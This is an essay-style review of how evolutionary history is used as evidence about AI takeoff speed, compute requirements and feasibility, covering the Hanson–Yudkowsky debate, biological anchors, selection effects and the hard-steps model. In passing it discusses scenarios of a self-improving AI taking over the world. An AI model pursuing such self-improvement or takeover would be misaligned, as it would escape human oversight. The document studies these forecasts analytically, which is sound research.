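# Evolutionary History as Evidence About the Speed and Form of AI Progress

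## What arguments from evolution try to show about AI

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence use the history of life as evidence about how machine intelligence will develop. Forecasters have drawn on the origin of the human species, insect colonies and human societies, arms races between predators and prey, and war. They do so partly because they have no better evidence. Before computers, evolution was the only process that had produced intelligence from materials without any, and nobody has yet seen a machine go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in every field.

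The most common example is human evolution after the split from chimpanzees. The AI researcher Richard Ngo summarizes the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Within a few million years of the split, humans became much more capable, at a rate far above earlier progress, so AI systems may at some point start to improve very fast too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. If such a modest difference enabled humans to reach the moon, they argue, a modest improvement might also make an AI far more capable.

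The strength of this inference depends on what made humans leap ahead, whether AI development involves the same thing, and what one wants to conclude. People have drawn at least four conclusions from this kind of history, and they often fail to distinguish them.

### Possibility, cost, speed and form

The most modest conclusion is that machine intelligence is possible. Natural selection, with no designer or foresight, produced brains that can do mathematics, and one case is enough to show that matter can think. Extending this to silicon requires the further premise that thinking does not depend on living tissue, which some sceptics reject.

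A bolder use of evolution is to estimate how much computation it took to produce human intelligence and treat that figure, an "evolution anchor", as a high estimate of what AI developers will need. The chimpanzee example is instead used to draw conclusions about speed, specifically whether AI will improve gradually or pull away in a short time. Other arguments concern the form of advanced AI, including whether it will be one system or a great many, and whether its power will come from individual cleverness or from organisation and numbers.

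A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Drawing all of history as a single curve makes this easy to forget. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil places the first chemical structures, life, brains, human technology and a coming fusion of human and machine intelligence on one exponential curve. A reader who accepts the early points is already partway to accepting the date of the last one. On Fisher and Severini's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. He made a "posthuman" future depend on two separate conditions, that superintelligence is feasible and that present trends continue, and he guaranteed neither. They find that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly over history and technological change, and much less over technical facts. If this is right, it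 matters a good deal whether the historical arguments are sound.

### Selection, training and takeoff

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some individuals that leave more offspring than others. In a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky contrasts this process with the formation of stars. A star that burned unusually long did not pass its long life on to other stars, so the lifespan of each new star was again a matter of chance. The first molecule that copied itself made some faulty copies, a few of which copied themselves better, and the next round of errors started from those. Selection is in that sense a search that builds on its earlier results.

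An organism's fitness is its expected success in leaving descendants. Selection pressure is the degree to which having a trait changes fitness in a given environment. Thick fur raises a mammal's fitness in the Arctic and lowers it in a desert, so a change of climate can turn strong pressure for thick fur into pressure against it. Selection also doesn't respond to future benefits. Even if a trait would let a species' descendants dominate the planet in a million years, that would not increase the selection pressure for it now.

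Developers produce most modern AI by a different procedure. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and adjustable numbers, the parameters, set the strength of the connections. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model of 2020 had 175 billion of them. In training, the program compares the network's output with a wanted output and expresses the gap as a single number, the error *L*. Gradient descent then works out, for each parameter *w*, how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step the other way:

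*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a very large number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is continuous if it follows earlier trends and discontinuous if it jumps well above them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested calling a takeoff continuous if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Ngo remarks that even Christiano's version would be much faster than any mainstream forecast.

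A gradual change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a pile of uranium. Adding a little uranium can raise the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from slightly below one to slightly above one. The reaction then runs away instead of dying out, even though there is no jump in the underlying physics. Human evolution can therefore look continuous when measured by brain volume but discontinuous when measured by what humans can build. A claim that it was "sudden" needs to specify what was increasing.

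Competition can be physical or algorithmic. Physical competition is decided by bodies, numbers, energy, weapons or territory. Bull elephant seals compete this way when they fight over a beach, where weight matters a great deal, and so did the armies that wore each other down with shells and men on the Western Front. Algorithmic competition is decided by better information processing, such as learning, planning, communication or strategy. A jumping spider competes this way when it plans a roundabout route to its prey, as did the British codebreakers who read German naval signals and helped convoys avoid submarines. Yudkowsky thinks algorithmic competition decides the contests that matter most, and illustrates it with "the gun against a lion's paws". His example also shows that the two kinds are hard to separate, because killing the lion takes both the human thought that designed the gun and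 a physical bullet made from mined lead.

### Why likeness is not enough

Nearly all the arguments have the same shape:

1. Evolution had some property X.
2. AI development resembles evolution in the ways that matter for X.
3. So AI development will have X, or something close to it.

Arguments from evolution to AI are ordinary arguments by analogy. In Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), the known case is called the source and the unknown case the target. Here, evolution is the source and AI is the target. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty, and it is hard to say when the analogy supports it at all.

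Analogies are hard to judge by counting shared properties. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, a further property of one has a 0.9 probability of appearing in the other. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and the person who presents the analogy usually picks the list. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do the same.

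In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth: they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. The likenesses were real, but Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about what else might matter. The philosopher Susan Stebbing was kinder to it because Reid claimed only that the idea was not unreasonable. Similarly, an analogy between evolution and AI that is too weak to yield a probability may still show that an idea deserves investigation, and many evolutionary arguments would be sound if limited to that claim.

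In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse shifted attention from the similarities between two cases to the relations within each. She required that, in the source case, the features it shares with the target be causally related to the feature one wants to infer in the target. She also required that no essential part of that causal relation be known to fail in the target. Physicists once understood heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. Hesse considered this analogy unacceptable once heat was found not to be conserved, because conservation was central to how fluids flow.

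Her causal condition is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that it shares a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. It was a good guess even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth. But Franklin could test his guess by putting up a rod. A forecaster of AI takeoff has no such experiment, and so needs a causal link more than Franklin did.

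Bartha's account keeps Hesse's idea but loosens it. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the projected one, and a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. The search for life shows why this test works better than counting similarities. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing and resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely, and so the extra similarity weakens the inference.

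At the far end lies a case in which analogy becomes proof. Suppose someone knew that a property *Q* is fixed by a short list of factors, *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ), and that source and target agree on every factor. Then *Q* must be the same in both. The price of a used car comes close to this, given its make, year, mileage, condition and accident history. Nobody has anything like such a rule for the growth of intelligence. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general formula for analogy exists, and holds that each one stands or falls on particular facts about the two cases; Bartha (2020) agrees with him about the formula. What remains is to ask for the facts, and three questions get at most of them:

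1. What caused X in the source?
2. Is that cause present in the target?
3. Is the source a fair sample?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what caused humans to cross the threshold. The possibilities they mention are communication, abstract thought, a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough, and something nobody has thought of. Not knowing the cause weakens the inference more than they acknowledge, because we cannot check whether AI shares a cause we have not identified.

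Most critics question whether the cause of the human leap is present in AI. Christiano, whom Ngo quotes, argues that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, while AI developers select for usefulness throughout. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap happened for "evolution-specific reasons". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that language may have transformed human ancestors when it arrived, but that AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so these may not act as thresholds for AI.

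The question about sampling gets less attention than it deserves. Human evolution happened only once. Aristotle illustrates reasoning from a single case with the argument that the Thebans' war on their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war between neighbours is an evil, so Athens should not fight Thebes. One case can sometimes support a general rule, as when a chemist runs a careful experiment on a pure compound, but the chemist controls the materials and knows the background, whereas no one controlled the conditions in which humans evolved. The case is also subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Any species that wonders how intelligence arose must come from a lineage in which it did, so it cannot infer from its own existence how often such lineages fail. A forecaster can also determine the answer by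 choosing which episode to use, such as the hominids for a sudden rise or some slower stretch of evolution for a gentle one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstraction

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these matters in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, while debating whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky had already criticized loose analogies that June in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, using the example of an engineer who builds a neural network and expects it to be intelligent because the brain is also a network. He compared this to pouring water on the ground to make it rain, and wrote that one should ask how a thing works inside rather than what it looks like.

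As a later commenter on the post pointed out, the example has aged badly because neural networks became the basis of the leading AI systems. Yudkowsky is still right that two things can share one property without sharing another, but he was wrong to treat a bad argument for neural networks as a reason to expect nothing from them. Critics of evolutionary analogies can make the same mistake if they conclude from the weakness of the chimpanzee argument that AI will improve gradually.

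Hanson disliked the contrast between surface and depth. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. Working out how hard a hammer strikes requires its length, head mass and recoil, while its volume and mass are enough to work out how hard it is to carry. Similarity also depends on purpose, so a hammer and a mask of similar texture and colour are alike for decorating a wall but not for packing a toolbox. For AI, Hanson proposed the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events, and machine intelligence could be another.

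Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that people draw abstractions from cases, either by noticing that the cases look alike or by reasoning about what makes them work. One can predict that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died, or because a compound in hemlock blocks the signals from nerve to muscle. The second prediction would hold even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. Someone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category has already made most of the argument.

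In early December Hanson added that new theories are very easy to invent, so people should try them on familiar matters, where data are plentiful, before applying them to remote ones. Researchers had studied the growth models for decades, but Yudkowsky's preferred notion, "optimization", had no such record.

Yudkowsky answered that several abstractions can fit the same past, so a good record isn't enough to choose between them. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It could equally describe progress per year, progress per dollar (with investment rising fast enough to hide diminishing returns), or progress per unit of human thought. These three readings imply different rates of progress once the researchers themselves run on the chips and think faster with each generation, which is the situation AI forecasters want to know about.

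Yudkowsky also asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have predicted humans. Hanson answered that observers at the time may well not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This weakens his case, since the arrival of AI might be just as hard to predict from earlier evidence. Hanson did not think this justified using untested theories, and he had a point, since a lack of reliable theories does not make an untested one reliable. His rule excludes abstractions that fail on familiar cases, but it cannot choose among those that pass. To choose among them, a forecaster needs a causal account of the sort Hesse asked for.

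### The positions and what divides them

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to advance suddenly. They argue that human history shows small improvements in a mind can have enormous effects, and that AI will probably show the same. Christiano and Pope argue that the human leap had causes that AI development does not share. A third camp attributes the leap to groups. Hanson shares this view at least about technology. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so he doubts that one small team or one machine will get far ahead of everyone else. Beyond the question of speed, others expect competition among AI systems to shape their character, much as it shaped the character of organisms.

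These camps disagree about method, and also about whether humans became dominant mainly through better individual brains or through shared culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations. The chimpanzee comparison applies directly to a single AI if brains mattered most, but to populations of AIs and how well they learn from one another if culture did.

People also disagree about whether AI training searches for solutions the way evolution does. Gradient descent and natural selection both improve something in small steps, but so do many processes that otherwise have little in common. Pope's objection is based on the differences between gradient descent and natural selection.

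The remaining question is whether AI progress so far matches any of the evolutionary patterns. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the curve is smooth but argue that this is no reassurance, because the brains of human ancestors also grew gradually.

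## Evolution as proof that machine intelligence is possible and as a ceiling on its cost

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared thinking machines with aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people could fly, and animals with brains likewise showed that intelligence was possible. Moravec concluded that engineers should be able to produce intelligence too, and "in short order". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more briefly, saying that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

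Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, fill in the missing steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not exceedingly hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

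The inference from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve depends on engineers having foresight, which natural selection lacks. Engineers can work from a theory, plan several steps ahead and abandon a design altogether. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are fairly easy for modern people and hard for evolution. If engineers are generally better than evolution at searching for designs, the effort evolution needed is an upper bound on the effort they will need.

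Engineers do not outperform evolution at everything, or at least not right away. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that if they did, the supercomputers of the 1980s should have come closer to a spider's agility and eyesight. Shulman and Bostrom add that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

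Another version of the argument assumes less about what engineers can do, because computers can imitate natural selection directly. A genetic algorithm makes many varied copies of a program, keeps those that do best on some test, and varies them again. If human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce, a big enough computer running such an algorithm should produce it too, even if nobody understands the result. This leaves the question of how big the computer would have to be.

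### The cost of repeating evolution

The usual estimate counts only the computation done by nervous systems. It multiplies the number of neurons alive at a typical moment by the operations needed to simulate one neuron for a second, and by the number of seconds neurons have existed.

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. A fruit fly has 10⁵ neurons and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so it is generous to give every insect a fruit fly's brain. That makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small crustaceans gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each. Very simple models of a neuron use about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and a billion years is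 about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. So:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP per neuron per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP

The computation needed to simulate each neuron is the least certain of these figures. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, uses 1.2 million operations per second, and more detailed models use up to 10,000 times as many. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units need 100 to 1,000 times fewer than simple models of individual neurons. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimate that finishing the simulation in a year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. (Their inputs give a low end of 10³⁴ operations per second rather than 10³¹, so the low end of the total should be about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations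 per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of growth at that rate would have raised the top supercomputer speed to about 10³¹.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in a 2020 report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. She supposed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that each did as much computation as a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that this evolution anchor was one of six hypotheses about how much biological computation AI developers would have to match. Cotra gave it a weight of 10%. Her lifetime anchor used the computation a single human brain does as it grows up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or some thirty years. It is so much smaller than the evolution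 anchor because it leaves out the computation that went into finding the brain's design.

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a ceiling only in a loose sense, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate one. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of criticisms of Cotra's figure, lists one estimate of 10⁴⁵ FLOP for a simulation of the whole Earth and another of 10⁶⁰ for a simulation down to the molecules. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary, since programs already learn in very abstract settings such as theorem proving and simple games. They also expect large savings in computation, because much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites. But they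 could not say whether the savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Developers with 10⁴¹ FLOP, and a test environment that takes little enough computation to simulate, would have good reason to expect success.

### Training runs in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest training run of 2026 for which a compute figure is public. In *AI: AI Loops 101*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI had listed before then was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

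| | Operations (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 1,000 times smaller |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times larger |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 300 quadrillion times larger |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would cover the remaining fourteen orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor in about twenty years. But part of the growth comes from rising spending, and nobody can keep increasing spending long enough to get there at that rate.

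The comparison slightly favors the machines, because training compute, as Epoch AI uses the term, covers only the final run and not the experiments before it, whereas the figure for evolution includes every failed lineage. Those experiments cannot plausibly account for a factor of 100 trillion. The contribution of the training data is harder to quantify. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with much of what evolution and human culture had already produced.

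Developers had passed the lifetime anchor by 2022, when Google trained its PaLM language model with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM was nowhere near a substitute for an educated adult, so the lifetime anchor was too low, at least for the methods of the time. The evolution anchor now looks far too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics, for a model trained with fourteen orders of magnitude less compute than that anchor.

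None of this refutes the ceiling, since AI could always have needed less computation than evolution used, but it makes the ceiling less useful. In 2012, someone who doubted that engineers would find any shortcut could plan around evolution's computation as a worst case. Anyone who still thinks AI needs about that much has to explain how machines gained so much ability with a hundred-trillionth of it. The human abilities that machines still lack may require vastly more computation than the ones they have, but nothing in the calculation is evidence for this. Evolution also matters less now as proof that machine intelligence is possible, because existing AI systems are more direct evidence.

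### Can the anchors date AI?

Cotra combined her anchors with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach hopeless. His 2021 essay is a series of imaginary conversations in which he invented most of his opponents' lines. It begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that a human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match this by about then. Supercomputers reached that speed slightly early, in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around that time.

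In a later scene, someone estimates that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He says that comparison is worthless because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because people know less about it.

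Yudkowsky also objected to treating such a figure as equally likely to be too high or too low. People keep finding methods that need less computing power and seldom forget them, so the amount needed by the most efficient method known today is predictably an overestimate. When AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart only the first reasonably well. Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts, which builds a network from smaller specialised parts, as an example of a technique that might change how much computing power is needed. He doubted it would succeed, but many leading models now use it, which supports his broader argument that methods keep improving.

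Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound on the arrival date of transformative AI for an attempt to pinpoint it. He thought Cotra's framework was better suited to estimating when developers would have so much computing power that they would probably succeed by some method, and he did not read her as assuming that they would use the methods of 2020.

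Yudkowsky's own argument supports part of this reply, because if 10⁴³ is predictably an overestimate, it can serve as an upper bound. But an upper bound can give only a latest date, and Cotra also gave a median. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that many of Cotra's assumptions had held up but that a forecast in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting models built on computing trends now have central estimates in the 2030s.

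### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

All of these estimates assume that a single run of evolution on a single Earth is enough. If intelligence evolved on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, a programmer who simulated the Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce it, and might have to simulate something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to succeed once. In that case, 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be an upper limit on the computation needed. Our own existence doesn't rule this out because of an observation selection effect. The inhabitants of any planet where intelligence evolved would find that evolution had produced them, however rarely that happens.

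Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar. Humans could have lived on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the existence of sonar is fair evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve. The existence of intelligence is much weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because humans could not have lived on a planet where it never did.

How much weaker depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if each were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

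Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Before anyone sees a room number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, while under SIA tails is 100 times as likely because it would result in 100 times as many people. Now suppose someone learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 person in 100 would be if it landed tails, so the odds under SSA become 100 to 1 for heads. Under SIA, the same discovery cancels the 100 to 1 odds for tails and leaves the two outcomes equally likely.

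The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose we start with even odds that evolving intelligence is "easy" (it happens on 1 in 10 planets with life) or "hard" (1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰). Let *N* be the number of planets with life, and assume it is large enough that some civilisations exist in either case.

- **SSA:** A randomly chosen civilisation is certain to find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether evolution is easy or hard. The odds stay at 1 to 1.
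- **SIA:** There are *N*/10 civilisations if it is easy and *N*/10¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is hard. The odds become 10⁹⁹⁹ to 1 for easy.

Under SIA, almost no evidence could make the hard hypothesis likely. If biologists found evidence that favoured it by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁵ to 1 against it. This is a suspiciously strong conclusion to draw from hardly any biology. SIA similarly requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it.

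Even SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves quickly everywhere, because observations like ours would then be rarer. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and nobody has seen any aliens. Still, someone who accepts SIA has little reason to worry that human evolution was a fluke. To rule that out, everyone else needs facts about the history of life that the selection effect does not guarantee. To account for selection effects, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* adjusts Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude, far less than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

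### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Every step required for human intelligence must have happened at least once among human ancestors, or humans would not exist. But observers could exist without any step having happened twice or in another branch of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently, is therefore evidence that the trait is not extremely improbable.

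The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have memory, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition. Evolution has produced complex learning and tool use several times, so getting there from a worm-like animal probably did not need extraordinary luck.

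The luck could have come earlier, in the common ancestor of all these animals. They inherited their nervous systems from it, and nervous systems appear to have evolved only once. That ancestor, a worm, may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes show that traits that look like separate inventions can share older parts. Those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. The land animals may also share a later stroke of luck. Some older fossil data suggest that relative brain size hardly increased during the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants are clever for partly the same reason as humans, which makes them weaker as independent cases.

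Evolution may also have needed luck later, to get from the abilities of a crow to those of a person, since no other living species has got that far. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this absence proves little, because humans have driven many species extinct and are the dominant tool-users, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second. A more awkward possibility is that the brains of crows and octopuses work in a way that evolution could not have extended much further, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a general intelligence by improving its chess, even though such programs already beat every human at the game.

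AI is the closest thing to a second crossing of that gap. Observers could easily have existed in a world where nobody could build AI, so the selection effect doesn't undermine the evidence from AI's success. But AI is not an independent case, because engineers took the idea of neural networks from brains and trained the networks on human writing.

### The timing of the hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, in most cases, than planets stay habitable. On Earth it took more than 4 billion years, and the planet will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, until the expanding sun evaporates the oceans. (Carter used a longer estimate of the habitable period.) It is odd that the two periods are so similar, since nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved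 far faster, it would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter thought it more likely that humans are a rare exception to a much slower process, and any such exception has to occur while its planet is still habitable.

The same dates limit how many improbable steps there can have been. A "hard step" in Carter's model is one that would on average take longer than the planet's habitable life. Hanson illustrated this with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we look only at the attempts that succeed. In one such attempt, the three longest times were 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, too similar to tell which lock was the 100-hour one. When all five locks must be opened within an hour, the hard ones take about equally long on average, and the time left at the end averages about the same.

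The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, then among similar planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is:

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

For seven steps this is 21%, the figure Hanson obtained. For twenty it is about 1%, and for a hundred it is about 2 in 10 billion. Shulman settles on between zero and seven hard steps. The timing is therefore evidence against very easy evolution, as Carter said, but it is also strong evidence against a large number of hard steps. Since hard steps are spread more or less at random across the available time, two of them are unlikely to occur close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

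In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three co-authors proposed that there may have been no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they argue that the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and some of their necessary forerunners, partly for lack of oxygen. On their account, each stage could begin only when the environment allowed it, and humans arrived late because the environment changed slowly. Innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have evolved several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first success may have prevented later ones. This alternative reading of the record is unproven, but if it is right, Carter's coincidence is no longer a reason to think intelligence improbable. The model's limit on the number of hard steps would no longer apply either, but the evolutionary argument would not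 need that limit if there were no hard steps.

The implications for AI depend on where any hard steps were. Developers do not have to invent the cell or the multicellular body, because they already have computers and can study the nervous systems of living animals. Early hard steps like these would therefore make intelligence rare in the universe without making it hard to build. Few or no hard steps seem to lie between chimpanzees and humans, and Shulman infers that human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI reaches the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

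## The case that human evolution predicts a sudden rise in AI ability

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed every human at such work could therefore design a still better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence comes from using existing intelligence to improve it. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the process dies out. Machines offered little evidence about these returns, so Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looked for evidence in hominids, the line that led to humans after the split from chimpanzees.

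He had already used the same history in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue from his debate with Hanson. Its two observers have watched the universe up to the arrival of hominids but have never met an intelligence. The Skeptic points out that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years and have made nothing better than a hand axe. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer expects brains to beat natural selection by a factor of a thousand, but even he thinks it is bold to predict that a billion years from now, brains will design a thousand-part machine in ten years.

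The dialogue is a fair warning against assuming that a new process will keep to the pace of the old ones. But one could write a similar dialogue about any invention, including those that came to nothing, so it doesn't show that AI will be like brains. The 2013 paper makes the positive case:

1. Natural selection pushed hominid intelligence upward at a roughly steady rate.
2. Successive gains did not take longer and longer.
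3. A self-improving AI would do its own pushing, and would push harder as it became more intelligent.
4. So its intelligence should rise much faster than that of hominids did.

Humans have never done what the third step describes. They have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in more farming, science and computing, but have not been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

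### Did each gain take longer than the last?

Yudkowsky estimates that about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Mutation, recombination and selection worked in much the same way throughout mammalian evolution, so if the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken something like 32 million years. This assumes that the two steps were about equally large, and Yudkowsky admits that he is comparing three convenient names in the fossil record. He gives more weight to brain size, which grew at a constant or moderately increasing rate.

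He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up, so chimpanzees should have had some simple form of language by the time hominids had full grammar. Poison is closer to this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

Perhaps the pressure was not steady. As hominids did more with their brains, more of their competition presumably depended on brains, so a constant rate of improvement could hide rising difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure probably rose but argues that this leaves limited room for falling returns. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*. Then:

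chance that it spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

time it takes to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

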